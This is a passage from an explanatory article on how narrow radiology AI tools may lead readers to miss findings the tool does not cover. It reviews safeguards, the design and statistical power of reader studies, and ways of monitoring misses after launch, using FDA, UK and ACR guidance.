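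False alarms also add up with more tools. If each tool wrongly flags 5% of scans and the tools err independently, five tools would falsely flag 23% of scans that have none of the listed findings, and ten would flag 40%. Rare findings make the problem worse. If 4 in 1,000 lung scans show a suspicious breast lesion, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag about 3.6 true lesions and 50 false ones per 1,000 scans.

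The gain depends on how much of the list the new tool covers. In the invented programme, one reader notices 300 of the 500 non-target findings that need action. A second tool that covers a fifth of the 200 missed findings, and catches 90% of those it covers, would add 36 and leave 164 unnoticed. The tool may well be worth the effort if it covers a common or dangerous finding.

Software that covers many conditions could do better. In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* reported on AI models that examine a whole scan and draft their findings in ordinary language for the radiologist to edit. The company ran them on 237,905 past CT and X-ray examinations and assessed 50 conditions. Panels of radiologists reviewed a random subset of the flagged cases without knowing whether a finding came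 from the AI or the original report.

According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies, the models found additional confirmed cases of every condition, about 40% more on average and 50.4% more for masses in the pancreas. If the gain was 40%, the original reports included at most 71% of the known cases. That is plausible given how often radiologists miss findings they weren't looking for, but the 40% figure comes from an internal company study, and the announcement doesn't include the number of false alarms per scan. The FDA has not authorised the models. It has given the chest X-ray model a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not certify performance.

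Of the products in these studies that are on sale, the Dutch hospitals' chest X-ray system comes closest to a broad check, but it covers only seven kinds of finding. It has European approval and evidence from outside the company.

Broad software also changes the human task, because a radiologist who edits a draft report may correct what it contains without noticing what it leaves out. A report that looks complete could be more reassuring than an unmarked image. The programme would still need a list of what the software does not cover, though the list would be shorter and readers might find it harder to remember.

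### Liability and the incentive to look twice

Readers also respond to the consequences of their mistakes. Topff and colleagues note that missed lung cancer is one of the most common reasons for malpractice claims against radiologists. In a 2026 experiment with mock jurors, about 75% faulted a radiologist who had read the image once, while 53% faulted one who had read it twice.

If real jurors think like the mock jurors, radiologists have a legal reason to accept a second reading, and hospitals have a reason to record it. Hospitals could document both readings by recording a time-stamped opinion before the AI output appears and a second opinion after it. But more than half of the mock jurors still blamed the radiologist who read twice, so a second reading offers limited legal protection. The experiment measured blame, not whether a second reading finds more disease.

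Fear of lawsuits may also lead radiologists to spend the second look searching again for the target disease rather than for other conditions, because missing the target disease is the most likely reason to be sued. A written protocol like the English lung programme's gives them a better incentive. Software that runs after the report needs a similar rule, because a hospital that stores thousands of disagreements without reviewing them would have a record of possible misses that nobody acted on.

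### How well each safeguard has been tested

In the table, "non-target" includes findings from experiments without AI. Readers in those experiments had one main target or an added nodule, and the researchers counted other findings. No study in this section tested a safeguard on non-target findings while readers used a narrow tool.

| Safeguard | Tested on | Result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opinion before AI output | Target findings only, without a comparison of timings (De Boo and colleagues) | No clear benefit | Gives up time saved in the first search |
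| Reminders, or a separate question about other findings | Non-target findings, with volunteers (Nartker and colleagues) | No benefit | A little time |
| Checklist with an answer for each item | Non-target findings, with volunteers (Nartker and colleagues) and X-ray readers (Berbaum and colleagues) | Fewer misses among volunteers, no clear benefit among X-ray readers | From seconds to several minutes per scan |
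| Checklist used alongside AI | Target findings only (McLaughlin and colleagues) | No benefit in a very small study | Second reading of each case |
| More reliable marks | Target findings only, with volunteers (Moher and colleagues) | More targets found overall, fewer when a mark was wrong | Possibly a shorter search |
| Uncertainty warnings | Target findings only (Hall) | Higher sensitivity in early results | Possible false reassurance about the rest of the image |
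| Statement of what the tool did not assess | Untested | Unknown | About a second per scan |
| Feedback on the tool's marks | Target findings only (De Boo and colleagues) | No clear benefit | Staff time |
| Training to search the whole image | Untested | Unknown | Staff time |
| AI held back until after the report | Target findings only (Topff and colleagues; Russo) | Found missed targets | From 2 to 150 reviews per confirmed miss |
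| Second narrow tool | Non-target findings that the second tool covers (*Worthwhile or Not?*) | Found most of the unreported ones | More false alarms and doubtful findings |
| Software for many conditions | Non-target findings on its own list (Mosaic Clinical Technologies) | About 40% more confirmed findings, by the company's own count | False alarms not yet known |
| Documented second reading | Untested for detection | Fewer mock jurors blamed the radiologist | Time for a second look |

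## Testing the check before launch and monitoring it afterwards

None of the studies of safeguards counted non-target findings while readers were using a narrow tool, so a screening programme cannot look up how well its human check will work. It has to test that check before launch and keep measuring it afterwards.

Part of the test can be done without readers, by running the AI on past images and counting how many known non-target findings would reach a person. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* describes such a test of three TB programs on chest X-rays from 517 people with important diseases other than TB. The programs classified 87% to 97% of the X-rays as abnormal. If only those X-rays had gone to a reader, no one would have looked at the X-rays of the other 3% to 13% of patients.

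Every patient in that test had something wrong, so it cannot show how many normal X-rays the same programs would flag. A nodule tool would probably do much worse with breast masses, which look nothing like nodules. The programme needs a reader study to learn whether reviewers notice the findings that do reach them.

### Choosing and checking the cases

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is the most detailed published template. It is non-binding advice for companies that make software to mark suspicious areas on images. Much of it suits a study of non-target findings, but some has to change.

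Suppose a lung programme wants 40 scans with a non-target finding that needs action. It could choose four scans for each of ten kinds of finding on its own list, such as breast masses, kidney masses and enlarged lymph nodes. Searching old reports for these terms would leave out the findings that radiologists missed, so later diagnoses and new readings by specialists are better sources.

A panel has to settle what each scan shows before the study starts, and the FDA says that panel members should not also be readers in the study. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) found that the apparent benefit of AI depended on whose answers counted as correct. They asked 51 high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without AI. AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when they were scored against labels from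 a public image collection, which had also supplied the AI's training labels. A separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees found 23 of the images too uncertain to call. Scored against the panel's answers on the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The panel members often disagreed with one another, so their answers are not clearly better than the original labels.

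The same problem could hide a decline in the detection of non-target findings. If the reference standard comes from reports radiologists wrote with the tool switched on, any breast mass the tool led them to overlook will count as absent.

The study also needs a realistic mix of marked and unmarked scans. In the invented lung programme, the tool left about nine in ten scans unmarked, so about 36 of the 40 findings should be on unmarked scans. A study made up mostly of scans with nodules would test satisfaction of search but provide little evidence of how often readers miss findings when the tool marks nothing.

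### Keeping the findings unexpected

Readers who see a breast mass every few scans will start looking for breast masses. The FDA calls this context bias. Here it would probably make them search more thoroughly in both conditions, which could hide a loss that occurs in daily work.

Testing readers on non-target findings at their real frequency would take too many scans to be practical. If 5 in 1,000 people have such a finding that needs action, a set with 40 of them would contain 8,000 scans. A compromise is to use a set of 400 scans that includes the 40. One scan in ten then has a non-target finding, but each of the ten kinds appears in only one scan in 100. At four minutes a scan, reading the set twice would take each reader about 53 hours. Halving the number of ordinary scans would save nearly half of that time, but about one scan in five would then have a non-target finding, and readers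 would soon realise that the set contained unusually many.

The organisers can truthfully tell readers that the study compares reading with and without the software, and explain its full purpose afterwards. Some readers will guess it anyway. Comparing results on early and later cases may show whether they did, since readers who guess should find more as the session continues.

### Switching the AI on and off

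Each reader should read each scan both with and without the tool, so that the two readings differ only in the tool. The FDA describes a cross-over design that keeps the order of the readings from affecting the result. In the first session, readers see half of the cases with the tool and half without it. In the second, they see each case the other way.

*AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* describes a practical way to run such a test on heart scans. The researchers split six readers into two groups, each with a beginner, a more experienced reader and an expert, and split 119 cases into sets A and B. One group first read set A with the software's colour maps and set B without them, and the other group did the reverse. At least two weeks later, each group switched which set it read with the maps, bringing the total to 1,428 readings.

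Swapping avoids the weakness of the Nottingham study, in which every reader worked without AI first. Having readers look at a scan without AI and then immediately again with its output creates a different problem. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* used this order for every chest X-ray. The FDA accepts it for software meant only for a second look, but warns that the effect of the extra reading time may be hard to separate from the effect of the software.

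An immediate second look is worse than that for non-target findings, because it gives the reader another chance to notice a breast mass but no reason to withdraw one already reported. The study could therefore show gains but almost never losses.

Readers also need time to forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions, but that may be too short here, because a large breast mass on a lung scan is more memorable than a small nodule. A reader who remembers the mass will report it both times, so the results will show no change. A gap of several months is safer if the programme can wait, though more readers may drop out. Baltay and colleagues lost 17 of their 68 students between sessions only four weeks apart.

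Mallett and colleagues mention another option, the split-plot design, in which each reader interprets only some of the cases. A programme could use it to show each scan with AI to half the readers and without AI to the other half. Nobody would see a mass twice, but the programme could not directly compare each reader with themselves, so it would need more readers.

### Giving normal instructions and scoring everything

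Readers in the study should get the same protocol, reporting form and training that they will have after launch. If the organisers add "please report everything you see", readers will search the whole scan both with and without AI, and the results will reflect a reminder that nobody gives in the clinic. If the organisers ask only for nodules, readers may miss so much without AI that the study can hardly show whether the tool makes them miss more. The FDA also lists readers' knowledge of what the software marks as a factor that can affect performance. Results from readers who have just had a lecture on the tool's limits are weak evidence of how readers will perform in a clinic where nobody gives one.

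The organisers then have to count findings the software is not built to mark, as well as those it is. This is the biggest change the template needs, because the FDA recommends scoring that is consistent with the abnormalities the software marks, which for a nodule tool means nodules. A company could follow that advice exactly, show that its tool improves nodule detection, and never learn that readers using it had reported half as many breast masses.

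The review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* suggests that lung studies usually report results for nodules and lung cancer. In seven of them, trained radiologists became more sensitive and less specific for these outcomes when AI assisted them. Studies can also record other findings. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* included some that its software was not trained to detect, including enlarged hearts and hiatus hernias.

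Two people who do not know whether the AI was on should compare every report with the panel's answers. They should separate findings the reader never mentioned from those the reader mentioned but dismissed, because the remedies differ. If a reader reports an abnormality on a scan where the panel found none, the panel should check the scan again in case it missed something. Any report the panel still rejects is a false alarm. The organisers must count these too, to tell whether readers are noticing fewer abnormalities or just reporting fewer of the ones they notice.

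### Why 480 pairs are worth fewer than 480

In the study, 12 readers each read 40 non-target cases once with AI and once without, producing 480 pairs of readings. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Found with AI | Missed with AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found without AI** | 202 | 86 | 288 |
| **Missed without AI** | 38 | 154 | 192 |
| **Total** | 240 | 240 | 480 |

With the AI on, readers missed 86 findings that they caught without it (18% of the pairs) and caught 38 that they missed without it (8%). The result was the same with and without the AI in the other 356 pairs. Overall, detection fell from 60% without the AI to 50% with it.

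The standard error measures how much a result like this would typically vary if the programme repeated the study with new readers and cases. If the 480 pairs were independent, it would be

√[(0.18 + 0.08 − 0.10²) ÷ 480] ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

A loss of 10 points would then be more than four standard errors from zero, and chance would be a very poor explanation.

But the pairs are not independent. If one reader stops checking the breasts whenever the tool is on, that can affect up to 40 pairs. If one mass lies where the tool's display distracts readers, that can affect up to 12. Multi-reader, multi-case analysis allows for both by estimating how much results vary between readers and between cases, so that the conclusion can apply to readers and patients beyond those in the study.

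The design effect is the number by which this overlap multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error. For a crossed study it is roughly

1 + (readers − 1) × similarity within a case + (cases − 1) × similarity within a reader

Here "similarity" is the correlation between two pairs' changes. With invented correlations of 0.10 within a case and 0.05 within a reader, the design effect is 1 + 1.10 + 1.95, or about 4. The 480 pairs therefore carry about as much information as 120 independent ones, and the standard error doubles to 4.6 points. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 19 points, so the result is only just distinguishable from chance.

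The same assumptions show what other sizes of study would achieve.

| Readers | Non-target cases | Standard error | Chance of detecting a true 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 6.0 points | 39% |
| 12 | 40 | 4.6 points | 59% |
| 12 | 80 | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 24 | 40 | 3.7 points | 77% |

*Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of 51 such studies, reports a median of six readers, and 35 of the studies had fewer than ten. With six readers, the invented programme would fail more than half the time to detect that a tool made its readers miss a sixth of the findings they used to notice.

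A small pilot can replace the invented correlations with measured ones. *Four-dimensional Computed Tomography Imaging in Primary Hyperparathyroidism* used results from an earlier pilot and a program called iMRMC to calculate that each round of the study needed at least nine readers and 30 scans. Those numbers suit that study's question and should not be copied.

Finding no loss also doesn't show that there is none. If the 12 readers had lost and gained equal numbers of findings, the true effect could still have been a loss of 9 points. A programme should therefore decide in advance how large a loss it would tolerate, as the MASAI trial did for interval cancers, and launch only if the results rule out anything worse. Even 24 readers would probably be too few to rule out a loss of more than 5 points. Programmes that use the same tool could pool their readers.

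### Counting reports after launch

A reader study cannot fully reproduce clinical practice, because readers know that no patient depends on their answers. The easiest way to monitor actual practice is to count how often readers report each listed finding before and after the clinic starts using the AI.

A programme that screens 50,000 people a month, and whose readers normally report a particular finding in 2 per 1,000, would expect 100 reports a month. Counts of unrelated events typically vary by about the square root of the expected number, so the standard deviation is 10. A month with 80 reports is two standard deviations low. If nothing had changed, a count that low would occur in about one month in 44.

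That is a reason to look further, but it does not prove that anything is wrong. A programme that checks ten findings every month should expect two or three such false alarms in its 120 checks a year. The expected number must also come from a long period. If the 100 came from a single earlier month, which could have been unusually high, a fall to 80 would be only about 1.5 standard deviations. Over a full year, the expected number is 1,200 reports, and even a 10% fall would stand out.

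Rare findings are much harder to monitor. A finding that readers report once in 20,000 screens gives 30 reports a year, with a standard deviation of 5.5. A fall of 20%, to 24, can't be distinguished from ordinary yearly variation. The programme would need more than three years of data before such a fall reached two standard deviations. Grouping several rare findings helps if the AI affects them all in the same way.

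Individual readers have the same problem. Someone who reads 5,000 scans a year would expect to report the more common finding about 10 times, so a year with 6 reports is little evidence that they are missing cases. Comparing whole services is more realistic. Public Health England's *New report to quality assure national grading in diabetic eye screening* (2019) describes a statistical method for identifying local services whose grading results are unusually different from the rest. The method was meant for diabetic eye disease, but a national programme could use the same approach for reports of glaucoma or blocked retinal veins.

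A fall in reported findings can have causes other than AI. People returning for a second scan may have fewer new findings, a new reporting form may drop a tick-box, or a new protocol may tell readers to ignore small cysts. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises caution about before-and-after audits even for breast cancer, where such audits show larger gains than randomised trials do. Introducing the tool at different sites in a random order makes the comparison fairer, because the sites still waiting show what would have happened without it.

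Randomising patients is better still. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* (2026) describes EDITH, a British trial that is inviting 660,000 women. One group gets ordinary double reading, two groups get AI-assisted reading, and at least one person looks at every image. If the groups are equal in size and readers normally report enlarged lymph nodes in 1 woman per 1,000 (an invented rate), each group would have about 220 reports. A 20% fall in one group would be just large enough to detect, as long as the trial records these reports.

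The programme should also track how many reported findings later tests confirm, because the number of reports cannot show whether they were right. If reports fall by 20% but the number of confirmed findings holds steady, readers may just be reporting fewer harmless findings.

### Finding what nobody reported

Report counts reveal a change, but they do not give a miss rate. For that, someone has to look at the images again.

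In **blind re-reading**, a second person reads a random sample of images without seeing the AI output or the original report. England's diabetic eye screening uses a version of this, in which a second grader checks a tenth of the photographs that the first grader found free of retinopathy. For non-target findings, the sample must include images that the AI cleared, because no one has looked at those.

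Estimating the miss rate also takes a lot of re-reading. Suppose 5 per 1,000 people have a finding that needs action, and readers and re-readers each notice 60% of them. In 20,000 scans there are 100 findings. The re-reader notices 60, of which 24 are missing from the original reports. That gives an estimated miss rate of 40%, with a plausible range of about 29% to 53%. At four minutes a scan, the re-reading takes more than 1,300 hours. A sample of 2,000 would take a tenth of the time, but the re-reader would notice only about six findings.

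The estimate is also likely to be too low, because two readers tend to miss the same findings. Even if a re-reader finds nothing in 300 images that the AI cleared, as many as 1 in 100 of the cleared images could still contain a finding.

**Inserted test cases** are old images with known findings that staff add to the normal worklist. Readers see them at a realistic rate and under real time pressure, and believe that a patient is waiting for the answer. If 20 readers each get two a month, the programme collects 480 readings a year. Starting before launch provides a baseline. Readers should know the scheme exists, and staff must make sure no inserted report reaches a real patient's record. The AI has to process these images in the usual way, because readers could otherwise recognise a test case by its missing output.

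**Linkage to later diagnoses** starts from patients instead of images. The programme matches everyone it has screened against a cancer registry or hospital records to find people who were told their result was normal but were soon diagnosed with a disease such as kidney cancer. Specialists should then review those people's screening images mixed with images from people who stayed healthy, because a reviewer who knows there is a tumour in the left kidney will find shadows there that no ordinary reader would report.

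Linking scans to later diagnoses finds the misses that hurt patients most, including those on images that nobody read. But it is slow, and it cannot find disease that doctors have not yet diagnosed. Some of the cases it finds will not be misses, because the cancer was invisible on the scan or was outside the scanned area.

### What published guidance covers

The FDA guidance comes closest to addressing non-target findings when it recommends including enough patients with "concomitant diseases", or other illnesses present at the same time, to show whether those illnesses affect the software's performance on its own target. It does not recommend counting how often readers report the other illnesses. It also excludes triage software, which can determine how soon a person looks at an image.

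The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the four UK governments on screening, has been more sceptical of reader studies. In its *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), the committee warned that people behave differently when reading test sets, especially sets with extra cancers, and preferred trials that randomise women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. It also noted that removing low-risk mammograms could change how radiologists read the rest. The committee has since withdrawn the guidance and replaced it with an evidence review and a position statement.

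Under that guidance, anyone proposing a change to screening had to supply evidence about its wider effects, which could include incidental findings "not previously detected". This wording covers a new test that turns up more incidental findings, but not a tool that makes readers report fewer, although that loss matters just as much to the patient. The committee also wanted to know whether AI changes the "spectrum of disease" that screening detects, but its examples were different kinds of breast cancer.

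The UK National Screening Committee opened a consultation on the use of artificial intelligence in May 2026 and stated that it did not currently recommend automated grading of retinal photographs in diabetic eye screening (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Before any change, the programme could record how often its human graders report other eye diseases, because it cannot collect that baseline once software has taken over part of the grading.

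The main American document for hospitals that already use AI is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the college approved in 2026. It advises each practice to test a tool on local images against measures agreed in advance, track its performance, and review harmful events that may be related to AI. Practices may also monitor how often radiologists override the output. The document does not mention non-target findings, and override rates cannot reveal them, because a nodule tool produces no output about the breast for a radiologist to override.

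The college's monitoring registry, Assess-AI, has the same gap. According to the American College of Radiology, the registry reports how often the AI result agrees with the radiologist's report and compares the site with others. If the tool finds no nodules and the radiologist writes "no nodules", the two agree, even if both missed a 9 cm breast mass. Participating sites also send the text of their reports, which would allow a better check. A site could search that text for its listed findings and track their rates each month, separately for scans the tool marked and scans it did not.
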